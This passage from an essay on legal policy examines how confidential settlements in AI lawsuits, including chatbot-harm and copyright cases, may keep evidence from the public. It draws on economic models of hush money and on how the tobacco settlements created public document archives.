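Other plaintiffs question who makes safety decisions at OpenAI. Victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, allege that the shooter had violent conversations with ChatGPT and that OpenAI's safety team recommended referring the account to the authorities. They claim that officials responsible for public relations, including Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, overrode the team, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Internal messages and sworn testimony could show who is right, but an early confidential settlement would leave the public without that evidence.

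Besides money, the Raines have asked the court to order age verification and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. The audits could produce information long after the case ended, but the family could give up that demand in a settlement. The court could not then order the audits on behalf of other users.

### Why a private release does not bind a state

A release is a contract, so it binds only the people who sign it. A state attorney general who enforces a consumer protection law uses the state's own power to protect the public, not a family's claim. The US Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a federal agency in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) and allowed it to sue an employer even though the employee had agreed to arbitrate. The court wrote that "a contract cannot bind a nonparty". It added that an individual's settlement might limit the money the agency could recover for that person.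 A state might face the same limit if it sought compensation for families who had already been paid.

Kentucky became the first state to sue over an AI chatbot when it sued Character.AI in 2026, the year the families settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). The private settlements do not stop the state from demanding the company's records on design and testing. The bankruptcy may not either, because bankruptcy law generally lets governments continue suits that enforce public protection laws, although they cannot simply collect a money judgment.

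Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain that the eight states share the same lawyers and mainly accuse OpenAI of deceptively presenting harmful products as safe.

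To prove that charge, the states need to compare what OpenAI told parents with what its employees had found. They allege that the company released one model after another with too little safety testing and broke a promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The states also accuse the company of collecting and using children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants industry-wide policies, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

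States can also demand documents before they sue. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reported that New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on June 12 on behalf of 42 states. The investigation covers safety safeguards and data practices, among other subjects, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. Settling with every family would not end the subpoena, but the public learns less from it than investigators do, because states often keep material from an open investigation confidential.

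State suits can also end without the evidence becoming public. A state can settle through a consent judgment, a court order whose terms both sides accept. The public can normally read the order, including any payment and any promise to change the product, but the state need not file the documents that led the company to settle. An attorney general who wins money and new protections for children may see little reason to spend another two years fighting to unseal emails. Public records laws may help a reporter who asks for the state's files, but they commonly exempt trade secrets and some investigative material. A state can also give up its copies of the documents, as Kentucky did when it settled with the opioid maker Purdue Pharma in 2015.

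As with private plaintiffs, one group's settlement need not end the others' suits. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that Meta settled with dozens of states in August 2026 over social media's effects on young people but still faced other suits. Patton's *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial* (2026) reports that YouTube had reached a confidential settlement that June, a month before a trial in Los Angeles. The nine states suing OpenAI could also settle at different times, but a joint settlement seems at least as likely because eight of them share lawyers and make many identical allegations.

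### Families' privacy

Parents may have good reasons to settle privately, including to spare themselves and their other children a public trial. The evidence in a case like *Raine* includes a child's medical history and his most personal conversations, and a company that denies causing his death will look for other causes in his life. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial, along with photographs and eulogies.

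Companies can also withhold information from a family. Garcia told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages because Character.AI claimed they were confidential trade secrets.

The family's privacy and the company's secrecy mostly concern different documents. A court can redact a child's conversations and medical records and still make public the results of tests the developer ran before the child used the product. A family could agree to confidentiality for its own records alone, although a developer that is paying to end the case may insist on more.

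## Why both sides may prefer silence, and whether the public loses by it

A developer that expects other people to sue over the same conduct has a reason to pay a plaintiff extra to stay silent, and the extra money gives the plaintiff a reason to agree. The people who might have learned from her evidence take no part in the negotiation.

*Hush money* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) illustrates the bargain with a case against Xerox. A hazardous chemical had leaked into the groundwater near the company's plant in Webster, New York. Two families sued, blaming discharges from the plant for illnesses that included a teenage girl's rare cancer. In 1988 Xerox paid them about $4.75 million and relocated them without admitting liability. The judge sealed the whole court record and forbade the families and their lawyers to discuss the matter with the press or the public, so a neighbor who fell ill later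 would have had less reason to suspect the plant.

### What silence is worth: an invented example

Suppose an author sues a developer, and nine other copyright owners could bring similar claims. Each suit would cost the developer $10 million, including legal fees. The numbers are invented.

| | Documents stay hidden | Documents come out |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each of the nine sues | 0.2 | 0.6 |
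| Expected number of further suits | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Expected cost to the developer | $18 million | $54 million |

Silence is therefore worth 0.4 × 9 × $10 million = $36 million to the developer. The author's own suit would cost it another $10 million, so it would pay up to $46 million for a secret settlement but only $10 million for an open one. If she expects to net $7 million by continuing the suit, she will accept anything above that. Her share of the $36 million depends on how well she bargains, but even a third of it, $12 million, is more than her own claim could cost the developer.

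The $36 million is money that the developer would otherwise have paid to the other nine owners or to lawyers. It excludes what the public loses, which is the benefit to researchers, regulators and other writers of knowing what the developer did. Even if that benefit were worth $100 million, neither side could collect any of it, so they would still settle in secret.

Silence is worth nothing to the developer if the nine owners already know that it copied their works, because each then sues with probability 0.6 whether or not the documents stay secret. If five of the owners know and four don't, silence is worth 0.4 × 4 × $10 million = $16 million. A settlement that binds all nine as members of a class also makes silence worthless, because they have no claims left to bring.

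But documents can also make each suit more expensive. Suppose everyone knows about the copying, but internal messages would show that it was willful and raise the cost of a suit to $15 million. With 5.4 suits expected, hiding the messages saves the developer $27 million. By the time Anthropic settled *Bartz*, authors already knew from Judge Alsup's rulings which pirate sites it had used, so silence could no longer conceal the downloading. The company still had reason to care whether its employees' messages became public.

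The example also assumes that the documents would become public if the author refused to promise silence. Under a typical protective order, most of them would stay with the lawyers. The developer may gain more from settling before anyone files the evidence in court than from a confidentiality clause. A developer whose records show that it bought all its books would want other copyright owners to see those records.

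### What changes when the claims are alike

In *Hush money*, the first plaintiff does not know how culpable the defendant is or whether anyone else has a claim against it, but the defendant knows both. The plaintiff names one price for an open settlement and another for a confidential one, and the defendant accepts one or goes to trial. A trial always alerts the other potential plaintiff, if there is one. An open settlement is less likely to do so, and a confidential settlement is the least likely.

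Daughety and Reinganum find that confidential settlement, open settlement and trial can all occur in the same equilibrium. A defendant that expects another claim pays for a confidential settlement. One that expects no other claim settles openly if it is highly culpable and otherwise goes to trial.

The hush money has three sources. The first is the trial costs saved when more cases settle. The second is the plaintiff's offer of two prices, which helps identify the defendants who will pay more. The third is the later plaintiff, who may never discover that she has a case. She "implicitly provides some (or all) of the hush money", as the economists put it, because part of what the defendant pays is compensation she would otherwise have received.

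Being able to sell silence always helps the first plaintiff and hurts the later one. Plaintiffs may still gain on average, and the defendant may lose. A defendant with no other claims to fear can pay more because the two prices reveal that it is highly culpable. Daughety and Reinganum concluded that neither a general ban on secret settlements nor a general right to them was justified, and that judges should decide case by case.

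That conclusion assumes that a defendant's culpability in one case is weak evidence of its culpability in the next. This can be true of contaminated water, which might have caused one neighbor's bladder cancer but not another's brain tumor. The assumption fits AI copying badly, because a developer that downloads a shadow library copies thousands of authors' books in the same way.

Daughety and Reinganum (2002), in *Informational externalities in settlement bargaining*, studied claims that are alike. The defendant has the same chance of losing to each of two plaintiffs, and the second tries to infer that chance from how the first case ended. Let c be the expected cost to the defendant of one suit. If it fights the first suit, the trial alerts the second plaintiff and it faces a total cost of 2c. If it settles the first suit for an amount S, the second follows only with probability γ, for a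 total of S + γc. The most that a defendant on the borderline between settling and fighting will pay is therefore

S = (2 − γ)c.

If c is $10 million, lowering γ from 0.6 to 0.2 raises that ceiling from $14 million to $18 million. The extra $4 million is the value of silence about one further claimant, as in the invented example.

In this model, secrecy makes the first suit more likely to settle. The second plaintiff is less likely to sue, but if she does, her case is more likely to go to trial. Total trial costs fall because some second suits never happen. But the first plaintiff gains less than the second loses, so plaintiffs as a group are worse off, while defendants are better off on average.

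The least culpable defendants go to trial, but moderately culpable ones settle along with the worst, and more of them do so when they can settle in secret. Outsiders therefore can't infer from a settlement's secrecy that the evidence against the defendant was unusually bad, including in Universal's deal with Udio, whose terms are unpublished.

A case against the oil company Conoco shows how seriously a court may take the cost of publicity. Residents of two North Carolina trailer parks sued over gasoline in their drinking water, and Conoco settled partway through the trial. The judge sealed the agreement, but a clerk mistakenly gave a reporter a copy, and the Wilmington *Morning Star* published the main details. The court held the reporter and the newspaper in contempt and based the civil penalty on how much more Conoco would probably have to spend on future suits, when it faced more than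 fifty similar claims. An appeals court later reversed the contempt findings on procedural grounds.

For closely related claims like these, Daughety and Reinganum suggest that judges presume against secrecy. A judge could require the parties to swear that nobody else had been harmed in the same way, and could refuse to enforce their confidentiality agreement if such people later appeared. A developer that had downloaded millions of pirated books could hardly make that statement truthfully.

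The economists assumed that the two claims could not be combined, so their results do not apply directly to class actions. They also measured information only by its effect on the parties and on later suits. Daughety and Reinganum's (2013) survey of such models, *Revelation and Suppression of Private Information in Settlement Bargaining Models*, counts "more distant observers" of the legal process as another audience. Researchers who want to know how a model was trained belong to that group, and no claimant's gain or loss reflects what they gain or lose.

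### When secrecy makes products less safe

Secrecy could also affect how careful companies are before anyone sues. According to *Hush money*, a defendant has less reason to be careful if secret settlements lower the overall cost of being sued, and more reason if they let the first plaintiff extract more than the defendant saves through secrecy. In many cases, secrecy does not change the defendant's costs and so does not affect how careful it is.

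*Secrecy and Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) models the choice in more detail. A company with no competitors acquires a technology without knowing how safe it is. It sells the product, learns from complaints how often people get hurt, and then either keeps the technology or pays for a new one. Customers can see the safety record if the company's settlements are open, but have to judge safety by the price if they are secret. Secrecy also makes claims harder to prove because injured customers can't pool their evidence.

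The company keeps its technology if the product's safety, meaning the probability that it harms nobody, is at least

μ − t/(NL),

where μ is the average safety of a new technology, t the cost of replacing the old one, N the number of customers, and L the loss from each injury, including both sides' expected costs of settling. Suppose that new technologies are 90 percent safe on average, replacement costs $10 per customer, and L is $200. The company then replaces anything less than 85 percent safe. If secrecy reduces the number of claims that customers can prove, it lowers expected settlement costs and therefore L. With L at $160, the minimum falls to about 84 percent, and some products stay on the market that the company would otherwise have replaced.

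Secrecy lowers the average safety of the products sold, even if it makes claims no harder to prove. Safer products cost more, but customers can't check whether a high price reflects safety, so some refuse to buy. The safest products therefore lose the most sales.

These lost sales can make openness profitable. If secrecy does little to weaken claims, a company may even be willing to pay an outside auditor to confirm that it settles openly. Daughety and Reinganum point out that General Electric once hired an accounting firm to monitor its contracts so that customers would believe its promises about prices. But if secrecy weakens claims enough, the company prefers secrecy.

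In this model, less safety does not always mean a net loss. When only the company and its customers can be hurt, customers pay less for a product they think might harm them, so the company ends up bearing the full cost of injuries. It may accept slightly more risk under secrecy because settling costs less. Secrecy can also benefit one side without hurting the other.

But this reasoning fails when the product harms outsiders. Some of their losses affect neither the product's price nor the company's legal bills, so the company replaces dangerous technology too rarely even if its settlements are open.

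Families suing over chatbots are more like the injured customers, since a parent who can't learn how a company tested its product may keep a child away from it. Authors and musicians are more like the outsiders, because someone who pays for a chatbot isn't harmed when its developer copies a novel without permission. That customer has little reason to cancel a subscription over secret settlements, so more of the pressure on the developer to be open must come from lawsuits. The analogy is loose, however, because a company in the model finds out by chance how safe its technology is, whereas a developer chooses where to get its books.

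### Why the parties' interests differ from the public's

Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, explains more generally why people may bring too many lawsuits or too few. Someone deciding whether to sue, settle or go to trial ignores the legal costs that the decision imposes on others, as well as benefits to others, such as deterring future wrongdoing. Ignoring the costs leads to too much litigation, and ignoring the benefits leads to too little, so we cannot infer from both parties' wish to settle whether the public would be better off with a trial.

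A plaintiff deciding whether to settle has no reason to consider how much the public would learn from a trial unless it affects her payment. If the trial would reveal a source of training data that nobody else knew about, the public might gain much more from it than she would. But if it would only confirm again that a company used LibGen, the extra knowledge might not justify years of work by lawyers and judges.

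### Does disclosure discourage settlement?

A ban on secrecy discourages settlement only when the two sides could not agree without the extra money the developer would pay for silence. Defenders of secrecy often predict more broadly that fewer cases would settle without it. In the invented example, a ban would reduce what the developer is willing to pay by $36 million, but the two sides could still settle openly because the developer would pay up to $10 million and the author would accept $7 million. If the author were overconfident and expected to clear $12 million at trial, they could easily agree on a secret settlement but not an open one.

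In *Hush money*, Daughety and Reinganum find that allowing secrecy increases settlement under most but not all of the conditions they examined. The chance to sell silence sometimes leads the plaintiff to demand so much that a less culpable defendant with no other claims to fear goes to trial, although it would have settled if secrecy were illegal. The 2002 model supports the prediction for the first case but not for later ones. Anti-secrecy laws provide some evidence of how large the effect is in practice.

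A ban would also take away the first plaintiff's premium and make later plaintiffs more likely to find out that they had claims. If the ban covered only filed suits, a developer could offer extra money to settle before the plaintiff filed a complaint. The public would then have no docket, and the plaintiff would have to set her price without discovery. *Secrecy and Safety* warns that a ban on court sealing would push secrecy into private contracts, with even less judicial oversight, unless judges also refused to enforce those contracts.

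Magistrate Judge Levenson's concern about the Warner–Suno agreement was different, because Universal and Sony already knew they had a claim and only the terms were secret. Daughety and Reinganum give the similar example of a seller who hides the price he gave one buyer because he expects to bargain with others. Hiding the price may help Suno get better terms from the remaining labels, but that doesn't justify hiding how it trained its models.

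### Should courts produce public knowledge?

*Against Settlement* (Fiss, 1984) objected to treating lawsuits as bargains between the parties, as the economic models do. At the time, a movement in American law, supported by the Chief Justice and Harvard's president, Derek Bok, was promoting settlement as cheaper and gentler than trial. Fiss compared settlement to plea bargaining. A poorer plaintiff may settle because she can't afford to investigate her case, needs the money immediately or can't pay for a trial. The defendant can also lower its offer by the amount she would have spent on a trial. In Fiss's view, judges are there to interpret and enforce the values in the Constitution and statutes, which they cannot do if the parties settle first.

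Fiss was mainly defending judgments rather than access to evidence, but he observed that a chief executive may settle to prevent embarrassing disclosures about his own management, even when the shareholders would benefit from them. The philosopher David Luban made the case for public knowledge more directly in "Settlements and the Erosion of the Public Realm" (1995). He argued that lawsuits produce precedents and information that people outside the case can use, and that secret settlements take these away. He listed products whose defects he believed secrecy had helped to hide, including silicone breast implants and heart valves.

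The law professor Arthur Miller defended confidentiality in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1991. He argued that courts exist primarily to resolve disputes. Discovery forces people to hand over private papers and trade secrets for that purpose, and in his view this doesn't mean the public should see them. Daughety and Reinganum note that Miller also disputed the evidence of harm, arguing that sealed settlements had not caused further injuries in many of the well-known product cases.

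Miller's position is strong for the part of a settlement that licenses future work. If Warner had licensed its music to Suno without ever suing, nobody would have expected the two companies to publish the price, and a lawsuit does not obviously give the public a better claim to see it. Miller's position is weaker, and Luban's argument applies well, when a settlement leaves the public without facts about past copying. Universal's claim against Udio concerned recordings the startup had allegedly already taken, and musicians cannot learn from a license for new models whether the old ones used their work.

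Fiss's concern about unequal resources hardly applies to Universal, which is far larger than Udio. It applies better to a novelist suing alone or a family that needs money after a death. His wider objection is also somewhat weaker when other plaintiffs continue their cases. Sony, for example, can still get a ruling on Udio's fair use defense unless it settles too.

These arguments apply differently to class settlements. *Bartz* is hard to describe as a private dispute because it ended the claims of authors and publishers who had never sued. Anthropic also had less reason to pay authors for silence, since few owners of listed books could still sue over its past copying. But music publishers outside the class later used documents from the docket against the company, so even a developer that settles with a large class can benefit from keeping the evidence sealed.

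Issacharoff and Klonoff argue in *The Public Value of Settlement* that Fiss may rely too heavily on courts to state public values. *Bartz* gives them some support. Many owners of the listed books would probably never have sued over a single title, and the settlement gave them money and a way to check whether Anthropic had downloaded their work. But Fiss's concerns about consent and judgments remain. Owners who ignored the notice also lost their claims, and the parties settled before an appeals court could decide whether Alsup's fair use ruling was right to treat the pirated library differently from the training.

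## Tobacco: settlements that forced internal documents into public archives

American cigarette makers kept their internal research secret for about forty years by fighting lawsuits, not by paying people to stay silent. Smokers began suing them in 1954, and for decades the companies fought every case and paid no smoker anything. Much of what became public did so through two 1998 settlements with state governments, which required the companies to open tens of millions of pages to the public and to pay for the access.

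### Forty years of lawsuits and few documents

The early cases depended on whether smoking caused cancer and whether the companies could have known. In *Lartigue v. R.J. Reynolds*, tried in 1960, the jury found for the company, and the judge believed the jurors doubted that smoking had caused the plaintiff's lung cancer. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) points out that a Reynolds scientist, Claude Teague, had reviewed the research in 1953 and written that clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Ciresi and his co-authors, who represented Minnesota against the industry, are sure that Teague's report would have changed the verdict. That is an advocate's guess, but the jury never saw the report.

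The companies also made lawsuits too expensive for most plaintiffs. They resisted every request for documents until a judge ordered them to comply, and they obtained confidentiality orders that stopped one plaintiff's lawyers from sharing evidence with another's. Each new plaintiff had to start again. The music publishers suing Anthropic were in a similar position because they did not have the files that the *Bartz* lawyers had received.

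*Cipollone v. Liggett*, a smoker's case in New Jersey, produced the first significant disclosures in the 1980s. *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999) reports that this case and other injury suits of the decade brought out about 1.7 million pages. In a companion case, Judge H. Lee Sarokin found initial evidence that the companies had used their lawyers to hide research. An appeals court vacated his ruling and removed him from the case. In 1993, after ten years of litigation, the plaintiffs' law firm asked to withdraw, citing the cost. The court had still not decided whether the companies could withhold the disputed documents.

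The next disclosure was a leak in 1994, when Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, made public about 4,000 pages of the company's documents. Someone sent a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who put it in the university library. According to *The move to open*, the industry sued and lost. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* devoted an issue to the documents.

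### How Minnesota obtained 35 million pages

In August 1994 Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the industry to recover the cost of treating smokers. The companies offered to hand over what they had already produced in other suits. Many lawyers thought there was little left to find, but Minnesota refused the offer. *Decades of Deceit* gives these page counts:

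| | Produced before the Minnesota suit | Produced to Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Brown & Williamson | 1,350 | More than 4 million |
| Philip Morris | About 140,000 | More than 6 million |
| British American Tobacco (BAT) group | None | Several million |
| All defendants | Several million | About 35 million |

The court ordered the parties to set up a document depository near Minneapolis. It opened in November 1995. BAT delivered its papers to a second depository in Guildford, England. At first both were used for the lawsuit and closed to the public. The companies sent a lot of useless material, including thousands of pages on the beetles that eat tobacco.

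To search the companies' documents, Minnesota's lawyers asked for the companies' own indexes. The industry's lawyers had begun cataloging every document on smoking and health after *Cipollone*, and Reynolds told the court that its index had cost $90 million. The companies first denied having any indexes that fit the court's order, then argued that the indexes were protected as lawyers' work for litigation. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick examined samples and ordered the companies to produce basic facts such as each document's title, date, author and recipients, without the lawyers' comments. He calculated that five lawyers working twelve hours each working day, at a page a minute, would need nine years to read nine million pages. Minnesota won the indexes after 16 months, eight orders and appeals that reached the US Supreme Court.

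Minnesota also found that Philip Morris had not searched all the files of its foreign affiliates, which included a research laboratory in Cologne. A handwritten note from the files of Thomas Osdene, the company's former research director, said to ship all documents to Cologne and to send anything important to his home, where "I will act on them and destroy". Osdene invoked his right against self-incrimination when lawyers asked him about the note. In March 1997 Fitzpatrick ordered the company to produce the affiliates' documents too.

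### The special master and the privileged documents

The longest dispute concerned attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyer and client about legal advice. The companies claimed privilege over more than 230,000 documents, many of them scientific. Reynolds withheld more than 2,500 research reports by one of its scientists, Frank Colby, saying he had written them as a consultant to its legal department. In his deposition, Colby said that his analysis of smoking and health "was channeled through the lawyers mostly".

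Minnesota's first success came when one defendant, Liggett, settled separately and waived privilege over about 2,000 documents. The other companies still claimed privilege over them, so the question went to Mark Gehan, a special master (someone a judge appoints to handle part of a case). Gehan recommended releasing 834 of the documents, and Fitzpatrick agreed in December 1997. Unlike the labels that settled with Udio and Suno, Liggett was a defendant, and it gave up documents when it settled.

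Fitzpatrick estimated that reviewing all the other withheld documents individually, at five minutes each, would take 12,500 hours, so he sorted the privilege claims into categories by subject, such as scientific research, public statements, and marketing. Gehan read a random sample from each category, heard the companies' arguments, and made a recommendation for the whole category.

Gehan found that many of the documents contained science and no legal advice, so they had never been privileged. He applied the crime-fraud exception to others, under which a client loses the privilege for communications that further a crime or fraud. In February 1998, several weeks into the trial, he recommended releasing about 39,000 documents. Fitzpatrick adopted the recommendation. The companies objected that reviewing documents by category denied them due process. Their objection had some merit, since a sample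 can miss a letter that contains legal advice. Minnesota's Supreme Court declined to intervene, noting that a line-by-line review would be impossible, but it did not rule on whether the method was proper. The US Supreme Court refused to halt the release, and Minnesota received the documents on April 7.

In *The Decision to Reject the June, 1997 National Settlement Proposal*, Humphrey (1999), Minnesota's attorney general, describes turning down a national deal and going to trial. When he rejected the deal, Gehan had not yet held a hearing on any of the privileged documents. If the state had settled a year earlier than it did, it would probably never have seen those documents.

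### What the Minnesota settlement added

The companies settled on May 8, 1998, just before the jury was to begin deliberating. They agreed to pay the state about $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million over five. According to MPR News' *10 years ago today* (2008), they said the judge was biased and they could not get a fair trial in Minnesota, where consumer protection law was tougher than in many other states.

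Much of the evidence was already open by then. On March 28, in the middle of the trial, Fitzpatrick ruled that the public should be able to see more than 33 million pages. He had previously kept documents closed until a party introduced them as evidence. The companies themselves had asked for the change. *Minnesota Ordered to Make Public 33 Million Pages of Tobacco Data* (Los Angeles Times, 1998) reports that Humphrey had called their request a public relations ploy but applauded the ruling. Congress also subpoenaed the documents that had lost their privileged status, and most of them ended up on a congressional website.

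The settlement's main contribution was therefore to keep the evidence available after the case was over. Both depositories stayed open to the public for ten years, and the companies paid about $1 million a year to run the one in Minneapolis. But after the case ended, the companies appealed an order that lifted protective orders on some of the documents, according to an opinion by Chief Judge Toussaint of the Minnesota Court of Appeals.

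### The Master Settlement Agreement

In November 1998 the largest cigarette companies settled with 46 other states. The Master Settlement Agreement (copy from the Idaho Attorney General, 2018) required each company to post on a website, within 180 days, the documents it had produced in the states' suits. Until June 30, 2010, each company also had to add any documents it produced in new American lawsuits about smoking and health, within 45 days of handing them over. If a smoker sued in 2005 and later settled privately, the company would still have had to post the documents it had produced in that suit.

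The agreement also let the state ask the court, even after settling, to release documents that were still secret if a judge had already rejected claims that they were privileged or trade secrets. The companies could oppose the request, but they promised not to argue that the settlement had ended the court's power to decide. In *Bartz*, by contrast, the judge sealed the remaining discovery filings because the case had settled.

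The agreement required three industry organizations, including the Council for Tobacco Research, to close, and it required the companies to direct them to preserve all records relevant to smoking litigation. It had no clause like the one in *Bartz* that requires Anthropic to destroy its pirated books, though the tobacco papers did not belong to the plaintiffs.

But the exceptions were wide. A company could withhold anything it still claimed was privileged, a trade secret, or "confidential or proprietary business information". It could also withhold documents because of personal privacy, a contract with a third party, or a protective or sealing order. An AI developer with the same exceptions could withhold most records of how it chose and mixed its training data.

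### How a racketeering judgment extended access

The federal government sued the major tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts* (Rotman, Ballweg and Gray, 2022) reports that documents from the state lawsuits informed her 1,682-page ruling, which identified 145 acts of racketeering. Two settlements had kept those documents available, and thus helped the government win a judgment against most of the same companies.

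Kessler also extended the duty to disclose, which would otherwise have run out.

| | Minnesota settlement | Master Settlement Agreement | Racketeering judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 1998 | November 1998 | August 2006 |
| Where the public could read the documents | Depositories in Minneapolis and Guildford | Company websites | Company websites and the Minneapolis depository |
| End of the duty | 2008 | June 30, 2010 | September 1, 2021 |

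*Transparency as a remedy against racketeering* (Muggli, Crystal and Klausner, 2014) describes how much supervision these duties needed. In March 2011 the companies asked to close the Minneapolis depository, arguing that hardly anyone used it and that their websites contained nearly everything in it. Staff at the UCSF library compared the indexes and found more than 100,000 depository documents missing from the websites. The companies withdrew their request and posted the documents.

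The depository also had a locked room where companies could move documents they believed they should not have released. Kessler ordered them to account for its contents, and they reported more than 3,000 documents. By the end of 2013, over 2,300 were public again. Finding either problem required a second copy of the collection, an independent librarian and a judge who still had authority over the case.

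The companies also agreed to pay $6.9 million over four years to improve the UCSF archive. In return, Kessler excused them from some of the indexing on their own websites.

### The archive and who has used it

UCSF's tobacco archive began with the leaked Brown & Williamson papers and now includes the documents that the settlements made public. Glantz (2024) reported in *UCSF adds 117k Juul documents to Truth Tobacco documents Library* that the archive held 17.7 million documents, totaling 103 million pages, in November 2024. The archive also holds papers from other industries, including a large collection on opioids.

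About 2.7 million of those tobacco documents came from the e-cigarette maker Juul, and the Juul collection has since grown to 4.9 million (Glantz, *UCSF makes 60,000 more Juul documents public*). North Carolina made a public online depository a condition of its $40 million settlement with Juul in 2021, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library. In 2023 six other states and the District of Columbia reached a joint settlement that opened more than two million further documents. States can therefore win public release of documents in much smaller cases than Minnesota's.

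Other plaintiffs were among the first to benefit. Minnesota's lawyers had copied the one or two percent of pages they thought most useful for trial. This "Minnesota Select" set came to about 380,000 pages, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *About the Minnesota Select Set*. Walburn reports that every other state suing the industry obtained it. Those states got the results of a search that had taken a team of senior lawyers years, so the industry's attempts to exhaust them were much less of a threat.

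Researchers have used the documents too. Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues (2014), in *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research*, found 361 articles on health topics that relied on internal documents from companies in any industry. Tasker's *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review* reports that 20 academic articles cited documents from the UCSF library in 2025. These counts show steady use, but they don't measure how much the research changed policy or smoking.

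*The “Ultimate Prize” for Big Tobacco* describes how the researchers Lee and Collin compared BAT's internal sales figures for China with official records of legal imports. The gap pointed to large-scale smuggling, which the company called "transit" trade. The Juul papers have had a more immediate effect. In May 2024, the news site STAT used them to report that two New York University professors who defended vaping had not disclosed ties to the company. Several journals then published clarifications, according to Glantz (2024) in *UCSF releases 350k more Juul documents bringing total to over 2.2 million*.

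The archive has also helped researchers study how companies try to influence regulators. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* traces how scientists, lawyers and executives coordinated what they told a committee advising the FDA on less harmful tobacco products. It cautions that the documents cannot prove the companies changed the committee's conclusions.

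### What the archive is missing

Gehan's review released only about one in six of the documents over which the companies had claimed privilege. Newer documents are especially hard to see. As of February 2014, the defendants in the racketeering case had listed 328,000 documents dated from 2004 to 2013, but Muggli and colleagues found that the companies had marked about 61 percent of them privileged or confidential. The researchers add that the companies' document policies discourage employees from putting sensitive matters in writing. A disclosure settlement may reveal less about a company's present than its past, because a company that expects its documents to become public is more careful about what it writes down.

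Some documents probably disappeared before any court asked for them. Notes of a 1986 BAT meeting describe a plan for a "spring clean" of loose papers before lawyers reviewed the files. A Reynolds memo proposed to "invalidate" certain research reports and said the company would remove them if its legal defense required it. Neither document proves that anyone destroyed evidence, and Minnesota Daily's *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers researchers consulted* noted that no testimony on the day the Reynolds memo came up in court showed that the company had removed reports. Still, *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, a study of the industry's international lobbying groups, warns that its findings are probably conservative because companies had destroyed documents. American Tobacco never fully complied with Minnesota's requests, and the judge told the jury it could assume the missing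 information was unfavorable.

Before the documents were online, researchers had to travel to Minneapolis or Guildford to read them. BAT ran the Guildford depository itself and, according to Glantz in *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public*, spied on its visitors. In 2011 the court held that the racketeering law did not give it jurisdiction over BAT, which released the company from Kessler's order.

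The collection is also biased toward companies that Americans sued. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* notes that Japan Tobacco was outside the Master Settlement Agreement and faced little litigation, so outsiders know much less about it. The collection also covers some periods better than others. *Tobacco is "our industry and we must support it"*, a study of Zimbabwe, screened more than 5,000 documents, most from 1981 to 2000, and had to use news reports for recent events.

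### Which of these conditions AI cases have met

Minnesota had three advantages that most plaintiffs lack. As a state, it could treat public knowledge as worth bargaining for. It had finished nearly all its discovery, including the fight over privilege, before it settled. And it settled after presenting its whole case, when the jury was about to decide, so the companies had a lot to lose by refusing its terms.

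| Case | State as plaintiff | Progress of discovery | Closeness of trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | No | Nearly complete at settlement | About three months away |
| Labels that settled with Udio and Suno | No | Unfinished at settlement | No trial near |
| Garcia's suit against Character.AI | No | Unclear | Ten months away |
| Authors and newspapers against OpenAI | No | Closed, with no settlement | Summary judgment undecided |
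| Nine states against OpenAI | Yes | Suits filed in 2026 | No trial near |

*Bartz* met two of the three conditions, and Anthropic faced potentially enormous damages, yet the settlement created no archive. The plaintiffs' lawyers represented authors who wanted compensation and the destruction of the pirated copies. A public depository would have paid the class nothing, and Anthropic might have offered less money in exchange for one. Humphrey, by contrast, represented the state, which had paid to treat smokers and would keep paying, so it had a lasting interest in what other states, doctors and regulators could learn.

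State involvement does not guarantee disclosure, because an attorney general may prefer a larger payment or a quicker result. In Minnesota, a private law firm ran the state's case, and a private insurer sued alongside the state. A class of authors could ask for the same disclosure terms if its lawyers were willing to give something up in return.

The suits that nine states have brought against OpenAI look closest to the tobacco model, but they are at an early stage and mostly concern the safety of ChatGPT. The authors' and newspapers' lawyers cannot share their evidence about copied books, so the states would have to request the documents themselves to build a public record of OpenAI's training data. They would first need claims that made the documents relevant, and their allegation that OpenAI used children's data without proper consent may be enough for some of the documents.

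## Opioids: sealed early settlements and a later public archive

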